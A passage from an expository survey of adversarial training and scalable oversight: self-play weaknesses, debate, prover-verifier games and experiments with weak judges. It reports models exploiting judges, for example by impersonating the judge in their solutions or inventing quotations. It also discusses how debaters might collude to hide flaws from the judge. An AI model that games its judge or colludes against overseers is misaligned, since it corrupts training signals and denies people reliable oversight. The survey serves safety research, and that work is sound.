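The hide-and-seek results support Ngo's claim about unrewarded skills, but provide little evidence about lasting motives. The agents' skills barely carried over to other tasks in the same world, and Ngo's argument depends on motives that survive a much larger change. A more capable agent might generalise better, so the experiment does not rule out such motives.

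Competition can also help with safety, because a trained opponent can find weaknesses before a hostile person does. Professionals and enthusiasts had used KataGo since 2019, but as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited either weakness before their adversaries found them. Gleave and colleagues recommend the method even for systems that will not face hostile opponents. However, finding a weakness is easier than repairing it. New cyclic attacks still worked on KataGo in 2024, more than a year after its developers began training it against attacks of this kind.

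### Language models that set their own tasks

Self-play has spread to language models partly because it does not need human examples. In 2025, a method called SPIRAL had a model play zero-sum games against itself to improve its reasoning. *GameSmith* (2026) followed by generating new zero-sum games for models to play this way. The attacker-defender contest that Liu and colleagues designed is another such game.

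In another approach, a proposer sets problems and a solver tries to answer them. *SPADE* (2026) describes several versions. In Absolute Zero, one model plays both roles on programming puzzles, and a computer runs the code to check the answers. The proposer's reward is 1 minus the solver's success rate, so a puzzle that the solver gets right in two of eight attempts gives a reward of 0.75. This formula alone would give the highest reward for impossible puzzles, so the designer has to exclude them. Another method rewards only problems that the solver gets right in some attempts but not all.

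*Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play* (2026) applies the idea to planning problems, such as how to use limited resources. The proposer writes a description of each problem, a mathematical formulation and a program that finds the answer. The solver gets only the description and has to reconstruct the rest. As the solver improves, it learns less from easy problems, which pushes the proposer towards harder ones.

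Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data*, go further and use no human text. A generator searches the space of all possible computer programs for data that a second model can learn from. The second model got better at predicting several kinds of natural data as the researchers used more computation for self-play, and the improvement was predictable. They call this an initial proof of concept. A model can improve predictably and still perform far worse than one trained on human text.

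Progress can stop early. R-Zero, which trains the proposer and solver as separate copies of one model, did better than a single-model version but levelled off after a few rounds. A later method that draws on a store of existing knowledge kept improving for longer. *J-Zero* (2026), which adds a judge to the proposer and solver, cites work on a "diversity illusion", in which the problems look varied but repeat the same patterns.

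When no program is available to check the solver's answers, some methods treat its most common answer as correct. If the solver makes the same mistake in seven of ten attempts, training reinforces that mistake.

The proposer may also find a way to win that teaches the solver nothing. *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (2025) points out that a proposer with enough freedom has a strategy the solver cannot counter. For example, if the proposer is rewarded most for problems the solver gets right half the time, it can have the solver guess a hidden coin toss. The same paper warns that two copies of a model may drift away from human language, because a private code can be more efficient. Success against copies may also not carry over to people. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split some money, and the other can accept the offer or reject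 it, which leaves both with nothing. A player who cares only about money accepts any positive offer, but people often reject unfair ones.

### What to check

A developer should save versions of the agent at regular intervals and play each new version against all of them. A cycle then shows up as losses to older versions, which wouldn't appear in games against only the latest one. The developer should also keep some saved opponents out of training, so that the agent can't simply learn to beat the whole test set. With 100 games per pairing and a win rate near 50%, the margin of error is about 10 percentage points, so detecting a small decline takes more games. Passing this test doesn't guarantee that the agent will beat new opponents. Tseng and colleagues' final defender usually beat the adversaries from earlier rounds but still lost to new ones.

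The agent should also play opponents from outside its training, including programs trained by other methods, people of varying skill, weak and strange players, and simple programs that move at random or do nothing. If an opponent beats the agent but loses to players the agent beats easily, that opponent has probably found a specific weakness in the agent.

The most demanding check estimates exploitability, which is how much more the best possible opponent could win against the agent than against perfect play. The developer freezes the agent and trains an opponent solely to beat it. *Beyond Reasoning* (2025) did this for a program that plays Liar's Poker, a bluffing game. Opponents trained against an early version gained about 1 point a round, and those trained against later versions gained less, which is good evidence that the program was becoming harder to exploit.

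This method gives only a lower bound on how exploitable an agent is, because a better opponent may exist. In the nine-round experiment, three of the adversaries did poorly against their defenders, apparently because their training had stalled. A developer can guard against this by training several opponents from different starting points and checking that the same procedure beats an agent with a known weakness. Tseng and colleagues found the gift attack by starting from an early adversary that had not yet learned the cyclic attack. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes a search that takes less computation, which looks for game situations in which an agent fails without training an opponent. The developer should report the opponent's training computation along with its win rate, and give the agent as much search in the test as it will have in use.

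## Using opposed systems to help a person judge

A person who scores an AI system's answers may reward whatever looks right, as the raters in the RLHF experiments did. Some researchers hope that an opposing system, as capable as the first, could find a flaw in an answer and show it to a person who would have missed it.

### Debate

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed training systems on a game with four steps:

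1. Two systems receive a question, and each states an answer.
2. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
3. A person reads the exchange and decides which system said the most true and useful things.
4. The winner gains what the loser loses, and training makes both systems better at winning.

The two systems are usually copies of one model, so this is a form of self-play. If people are too slow to judge every debate, a reward model can learn to predict their verdicts. After training, a developer can ask for an answer without running a debate, because a system trained by having its answers challenged should give an answer that would survive a challenge.

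The proposal rests on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues say only experiments can settle whether this holds in a given setting. If it does, they hope that at equilibrium both systems will tell the truth as convincingly as they can, and that self-play will find this equilibrium.

A debate can be short because it follows a single line of argument. Suppose Alice, one of the systems, claims that there are 12 primes below 32, when there are actually 11. The rules require her to split every disputed range in half and give a count for each half, and Bob, her opponent, says which half is wrong.

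| Range in dispute | Alice's counts for the two halves | Half that Bob disputes |
|---|---|---|
| 0–31 | 6 and 6 | 16–31 |
| 16–31 | 3 and 3 | 24–31 |
| 24–31 | 1 and 2 | 24–27 |
| 24–27 | 0 and 1 | 26–27 |
| 26–27 | 0 and 1 | 27 |

The judge checks that each pair of counts adds up to the previous claim, then checks that 27 is 3 × 9. Doubling the range adds only one round, so a debate about the primes below a billion takes 30 rounds, and the judge still tests only one number. If Alice had said 11, Bob would have had no false count to point to.

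This is an instance of a general theorem. Suppose the judge is an algorithm H that runs in polynomial time, which means that its work grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. Working alone, H can answer the questions in the complexity class P. If one system supplies a solution and H only checks it, the pair can handle the larger class NP, which includes puzzles like Sudoku. A debate asks whether

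there is an x₀ such that for every x₁ there is an x₂ … such that H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …) = yes

where q is the question, Alice picks the even-numbered statements and Bob the odd-numbered ones. If the number of statements can grow polynomially too, debate reaches PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

The theorem assumes that both debaters play perfectly, with unlimited computing power, and that the judge never errs. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) weakens the first assumption with protocols in which the debater with the right answer has the higher expected score even when it is limited to polynomial-time computation. No theorem covers the judge's errors, and Irving and colleagues describe the complexity results only as analogies.

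The one experiment in "AI Safety via Debate" used handwritten digits. The judge was a classifier that saw only a few pixels, and two debaters who could see the whole image took turns choosing which pixels to reveal. With six pixels, debate raised the judge's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%. The debaters could not lie about a pixel's value. Debate needs some constraint like this, because arguments don't help a judge who can never check any of the facts.

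### A helpful prover and a sneaky one

Another approach trains a system to write answers that are easy to check. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, first tested a language model without such training, rewarding it only for correct final answers to grade-school maths problems. Its accuracy rose, but it began solving each problem in several ways, one after another, and its solutions later became largely unintelligible. Contractors who had 45 seconds to judge each solution became slower and less accurate.

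The remedy trains two models against each other. The verifier, a small model, scores how likely a solution is to be correct. The prover, a much larger one, receives a prompt that tells it to be either helpful or sneaky. Each round has three steps:

1. Train a new verifier on solutions from the original prover and from the provers of earlier rounds, half of them correct and half wrong.
2. Start again from the original prover and train it in both roles against this verifier.
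3. Add the new prover's solutions to the mixture for the next verifier.

The rewards depend on the right answer to each training problem, which the developer knows. A solution earns −1 in either role if the verifier scores it below the average for its batch. The table compares the rewards for a solution that scores 0.8 above average with those in a GAN-style game in which the judge's score is the whole reward.

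| Solution | GAN-style reward | Helpful prover | Sneaky prover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | +0.8 | +0.8 | −0.8 |
| Wrong | +0.8 | −0.8 | +0.8 |

A GAN's generator can keep any flaw that the discriminator misses, but training penalizes the helpful prover for a wrong solution that convinces the verifier. Only the sneaky prover is rewarded for such a solution, and its solutions help train the next verifier.

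A GAN's discriminator learns to tell where an output came from, while the verifier learns to tell whether a solution is right. Kirchner and colleagues prove that at equilibrium the helpful prover's solutions are all correct, and the verifier accepts all of them and rejects every wrong solution. The proof assumes that the verifier commits to its strategy first and that a prover can be any function, which is not true of real networks. Still, it explains why this game should make solutions checkable, while a GAN's game only makes outputs hard to distinguish from the training data.

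Over the rounds, the sneaky prover needed more and more training to find wrong solutions that the verifier accepted. Its early solutions contained several obvious mistakes, while later ones might contain a single subtle one, such as a sentence translated into the wrong equation. Kirchner and colleagues also trained separate attackers. Some of these could still exploit verifiers that had a thousandth of the prover's computation until the fourth round, but none exploited a verifier that had a hundredth of it after the initial round.

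By the end, contractors could check the helpful prover's solutions about as well as the original model's, and the helpful prover solved substantially more problems than the original model. It solved fewer than the model trained on correctness alone, a loss researchers call a legibility tax. The contractors got worse at spotting the sneaky prover's errors from round to round, but this result comes from a pilot study that Kirchner and colleagues say had design flaws.

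Training worked when the verifier had between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the prover's computation. It became unstable when the verifier had only a ten-thousandth, and a verifier as large as the prover did not become more robust over the rounds. The method also assumes that solutions a small model can check easily are easy for people to check too. This held for school mathematics but may not hold elsewhere.

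*Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) splits the helpful prover into a solver, which learns only to be correct, and a translator, which learns to turn the solver's solution into a form the verifier can check. In its experiments, this removed the legibility tax. But the translator has to be faithful, or people will be checking an argument that the solver did not use.

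### When only the debaters have read the story

Most early tests of debate gave the debaters information that the judge lacked. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) used science-fiction stories of about 7,000 tokens, each with a question and two possible answers. Two copies of a language model read the story and argued for opposite answers over three rounds. The judge never saw the story, but a tool marked which of the debaters' quotations came from it. For comparison, they also tested "consultancy", in which a single model argued for an answer that was wrong half the time and the judge could ask it questions.

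| Judge | No help | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Language models | 48% | 54% | 76% |

People who had read the text scored about 89% on such questions in earlier work, so debate nearly made up for not reading it.

Khan and colleagues then made the debaters more persuasive by generating up to 16 versions of each argument and keeping the one rated highest by a model standing in for the judge. The judge's accuracy rose. Persuasiveness helped both sides, but it helped the debater with the right answer more. When they used the same method with consultants, the judge's accuracy fell.

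The consultancy result has a weakness, because the judge model believed the lone consultant about 90% of the time, according to *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a talk about this line of work. A judge that believed the consultant that often regardless of the argument would score exactly 50%, since the consultant is right half the time. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) used a better-calibrated judge and trained the debaters instead of only selecting their arguments. Debate was still the only method in which stronger arguing models made the judge significantly more accurate.

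### When the judge can see everything

Debate looks good in experiments that hide a story from the judge partly because the debaters supply the missing evidence. A future overseer may have all the evidence but be unable to follow it. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) therefore compared nine tasks in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*. Most of the tasks, including mathematics, logic and questions about images, hid nothing from the judge. The judges were language models, most of them weaker than the debaters.

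Debate beat consultancy on every task, though Kenton and colleagues concede that a consultant who is wrong half the time is easy to beat. Compared with letting the judge answer alone, debate clearly helped when the judge could not see the source text, but helped only a little or not at all on the other tasks. Where there was a source text, debate did no better than letting the judge read it.

They also let the models choose which answer to defend, which is closer to real use. A lone consultant convinced the judge as often when its choice was wrong as when it was right, so training it on those verdicts would have reinforced its mistakes. With an opponent present, the judge was much better at rejecting wrong choices and slightly worse at accepting right ones.

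In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tried to find out when debate helps. One model proposed a solution to a programming or logic problem. A second copy of the model, the critic, agreed or disagreed with the solution and gave reasons. A weaker model then judged the solution. The table shows how much the critic improved the judge's macro-F1 compared with letting the proposer argue unopposed. Macro-F1 is a score out of 100 that gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong solutions.

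| Task | Debaters | Judge | Change in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | +14.0 |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 |
| Programming | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | +1.4 |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | +14.0 |
| Logic | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | +15.7 |

The two small changes are statistically indistinguishable from zero. In those two pairings, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge mostly summarised the critic's opinion without checking it. In the other three, the critic was better than the judge, and the judge treated its objections as claims to test. Elasky and colleagues say that five pairings cannot establish a rule, but a developer could check both conditions with little effort before relying on debate.

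Most of the gain came from judges approving fewer wrong solutions. This kind of improvement is more useful for training, because rewarding a wrong solution teaches the model to produce more of them. Further rounds of rebuttal made no measurable difference. The judge got nearly all the benefit from one independent critique, whereas the PSPACE theorem relies on a long chain of arguments.

### People as judges of stronger models

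*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) tested how well people judged claims about COVID-19. Their accuracy rose by 6.9 percentage points after a debate and fell by 1.3 points after hearing from a single consultant. Language models playing people with particular backgrounds and beliefs were 78.5% accurate with debate, compared with 70.1% for the human participants.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, got a different result for models. They had copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debate little-known facts about science and technology, such as the history of supersonic aircraft, and arranged for about half the judges to start with a false belief about the topic. Debate raised people's accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while consultancy left it near 50%. GPT-5.2's accuracy as a judge rose from 84.9% to 90.4%,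 but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that narrowly missed statistical significance.

People's accuracy did improve, but it was still low at the end, at 57.6%. The five human experiments had 507 judges in total, or about 100 each, so the margin of error is about 10 percentage points, and 57.6% is not reliably better than guessing between two answers. Carro and colleagues also report that the benefit carried over to related questions, but that gain, from 50.6% to 58.4%, could easily be due to chance.

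When several people judged the same debate and cast weighted votes, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. No form of voting or discussion significantly improved the accuracy of groups of language models. In discussions among copies of the same model, a minority with the right answer gave it up more often than a minority with the wrong answer adopted the right one. In panels of different models, minorities with the wrong answer were the more likely to switch.

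### Training on the verdict

All but one of these experiments used debate to help a judge without training the debaters on the verdicts, although the 2018 proposal was for a training method. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained debaters this way in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, using a Gemini 2.5 Flash model on competition mathematics. RLAIF is reinforcement learning from a model's judgements instead of people's. One copy of the model, again called Alice, wrote a solution, and another, Bob, criticised it. A weaker model, which stayed fixed during training, voted eight times on whether Alice's answer was right. If six votes went to Alice, she received a reward of 0.75 and Bob received 0.25.

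Without Bob, Alice soon learned to exploit the judge. Her solutions began to include comments that impersonated the judge, and by 60% of the way through training, almost all of them did. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500. Alice's reward kept rising while her accuracy fell. With Bob, her accuracy reached a slightly higher peak and stayed there.

| Training signal | Peak accuracy on new problems |
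|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| Program that knows the right answers | 77.3% |

The stability matters more than the two extra points, because when nobody knows the right answers, a developer cannot tell when accuracy has peaked and so cannot stop training there. The players' results against earlier and later versions of each other also showed no clear sign of the cycling common in self-play.

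In early runs, Bob wrote longer and longer critiques, which convinced the judge, and he won on almost every problem. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues stopped this by limiting critiques to 150 words, which also ruled out long explanations of subtle errors. They think debate training leads players to exploit the judge by default, unless the designer restricts the players. One version of Bob's prompt told him to confirm correct solutions, but he was rewarded only for defeating Alice, and he learned to ignore the instruction. With a deliberately weakened judge, he invented quotations from Alice's solution. Letting Alice reply to Bob made up for much of that judge's weakness, even though her replies relied on capital letters and accusations.

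It is unclear how much Bob, the critic, needs to learn. In *Debate with self-play best-of-n optimization* (2026), the research group Arcadia Alignment imitated training by generating many solutions and critiques and keeping those that did best with the judge. On ten programming problems, keeping the solution the judge liked best raised the win rate but lowered accuracy. Adding a critic whose critiques were not selected in this way reversed the effect, and selecting the most damaging critiques as well made no measurable difference. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, however, found that critics that did not learn were no better than no critic.

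Both results could be right. Choosing the best of ten or twenty solutions finds tricks that the model already uses now and then. Long training can produce a trick that works on every problem, such as impersonating the judge, and a critic that never changes may be unable to counter it. Arcadia Alignment also used only 28 problems in its main tests, too few to detect a small benefit.

### Arguments with an error that nobody can find

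In the debate about primes, Bob always knew which half of Alice's claim was false. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes what happens when a debater does not know where the error is. The two researchers had tested debate with people as debaters and judges, and improved the rules whenever the dishonest side found a trick. But a dishonest debater could often build a long argument that contained a fatal error and no clue to where it was. Barnes and Christiano called this an obfuscated argument and had no fix for it.

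*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) gives an example from number theory. A fast test can show that a large number has factors even when finding them is infeasible. Suppose Alice claims that such a number is prime. She divides the possible factors into 100 ranges and states, for each range, that it contains no factor. Bob has run the test, so he knows that at least one of the 100 statements is false. If only one is false and he has to pick one to inspect more closely, he has a 1% chance of picking the false one.

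The judge cannot fix this by believing Bob when he says there is an error somewhere, because Bob could say the same about any long, correct argument. Irving raised a related problem in the 2019 slides for *Safety at OpenAI*. If Alice says there are no black swans and Bob cannot produce one, his failure is good evidence only if he would probably have found one if one existed. How much a missing counterargument proves therefore depends on how capable the debaters are, which the judge may not know.

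*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that an argument short enough for an AI system to produce can become impossibly long when written out in steps that a person can check. The judge can't follow every step of such an argument, so the protocol has to break it into parts. The debate can explore only some of those parts, and someone has to choose which.

In prover-estimator debate, Alice, the prover, still splits her claim into parts, but Bob, the estimator, gives a probability that each part is true instead of having to say which is false. In the example, he can give each of the 100 statements a 99% probability. If the statements were independent, the chance that all were true would be 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, so Alice's argument would no longer support her conclusion. She can do better only by showing that particular estimates are wrong, but she doesn't know which statement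 is false either.

This protects Bob as long as Alice cannot tell the parts apart any better than he can. The proof also assumes that the argument is stable, meaning that small changes in the estimates do not change the conclusion. Many sound arguments are not stable. A mathematical proof, for example, fails if a single step is false. The protocol therefore solves the problem only for arguments that meet these conditions, and it is unclear how many of the questions people care about have such arguments. The guarantee also depends on both players finding good strategies, which they may not do in training.

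### Judges who reward persuasion

Debate fails if judges find false claims as persuasive as true ones. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) tested this in conversations between people and language models. When people were unsure of their initial answer, the models persuaded them equally well of truths and falsehoods. People who were confident of the truth were harder to mislead. Arguing for the truth gave the models less of an advantage than it gave human persuaders, perhaps because the models were more persuasive in general.

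Debate adds a second system to object to the first, which these conversations lacked. But an opponent does not remove the judge's own biases. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) had people judge debates containing arguments designed to exploit them. Judges who relied on physical or concrete evidence were right more often, although the sample was small. No way of reasoning protected judges from the biases.

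Irving suspected in 2019 that debate can keep much stronger systems honest if judges reason above some threshold of ability, but that below it debate achieves nothing or ends in disaster. He thought people were probably near the threshold. He called for experiments that reward successful lies more than successful honesty, to find how large the bonus must be before honesty loses, which would measure the safety margin directly.

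Other proposals try to ask less of the judge by using word limits, verified quotations, or the juries that Carro and colleagues tested. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) has the two systems cooperate, rather than compete, to reduce their disagreement to a few simple points that a weak judge can verify. This removes the reward for defeating an opponent, but it depends even more on the two systems not colluding against the judge.

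### Could the two sides cooperate against the judge?

Debate assumes that each system will expose the other's lies. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025), which measured how well debate works as the capability gap between debaters and judge grows, lists this assumption as a limitation because advanced systems might cooperate to deceive the judge.

Debaters gain nothing within the game by colluding, because one side's reward is the other's loss. But they could have a reason to collude if they have goals outside the game. Suppose a win is worth 1 to each debater and a loss −1, but both would gain 5 from a plan that goes ahead only if the judge never hears about a flaw in it. A debater that stays silent about the flaw gives up at most 2 and gains 5.

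Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that advanced AI is likely to be catastrophic, wrote in a discussion of Eric Drexler's post "Applying superintelligence without collusion" (2022) that if 20 systems much smarter than people can all get a better outcome by cooperating, it is hubris to think that people can prevent it. In his view, the systems need not share goals, as long as their goals are not exact opposites and there is therefore some deal they all prefer. They also need not exchange messages if each can predict how the others reason and cooperates only with those it expects to cooperate in return. People cannot join such a deal because they cannot predict the systems well enough. Yudkowsky allowed that two systems with exactly opposite goals might betray each other, but thought that current training gives developers far too little control over goals to produce such a pair.

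Drexler, a researcher best known for his work on nanotechnology, replied that a claim strong enough to rule out promising approaches needs something like a theorem, with its assumptions stated. *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* sets out his case, adapted from his 2019 report *Reframing Superintelligence*. He asks which conditions would make collusion a losing strategy even for selfish systems, and concludes that developers can readily create those conditions for systems that only answer questions. Collusion becomes harder as the systems differ more in abilities, knowledge and roles. It is also harder if they do not share memories or a way to communicate, and if some earn rewards for exposing the rest.

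Suppose that each of 20 systems has a 5% chance of reporting a deception. If they decide independently, the chance that all of them stay silent is 0.95²⁰, or 36%. If they are copies that always make the same choice, that chance is 95%. Drexler's argument depends on the systems deciding independently, but Yudkowsky expects sufficiently intelligent systems to coordinate their choices even if their designers made them different. The argument also depends on people being able to recognise a true report, which is again the problem of the judge.

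Yudkowsky and Drexler disagreed less about weaker systems. Yudkowsky accepted that fairly weak systems might fail to cooperate with each other, but asked what anyone could do with them that would prevent disaster once stronger systems arrived. Drexler answered that systems that excel at limited tasks in engineering, planning and testing defences could help people build a world that would be hard for stronger systems to attack.

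Two-player debate meets few of Drexler's conditions. One participant in the discussion accepted his argument for large and carefully designed groups, but sided with Yudkowsky about debate between two unconstrained systems. The debaters that Kenton, Janzer and colleagues trained shared all their parameters. In his slides, Irving proposes letting the debaters see each other's thoughts, so that one of them, Bob, could point out a malicious thought and interpretability tools could show it to the judge. This would make lies easier to expose if Bob wants to expose them, but otherwise it would make it easier for the debaters to cooperate.

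In the closest existing test of Yudkowsky's argument, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues told Alice to give wrong answers and Bob to lead a weakened judge to the wrong verdict, so both were instructed to mislead the same judge. Training on opposed rewards overrode Alice's instruction, and her accuracy peaked at about the same level as without the instruction. Bob kept inventing errors in her work, since that also won debates. The test is mild because these models were only prompted to mislead the judge and had nothing to gain from obeying, while Yudkowsky's argument concerns systems that would gain from it.
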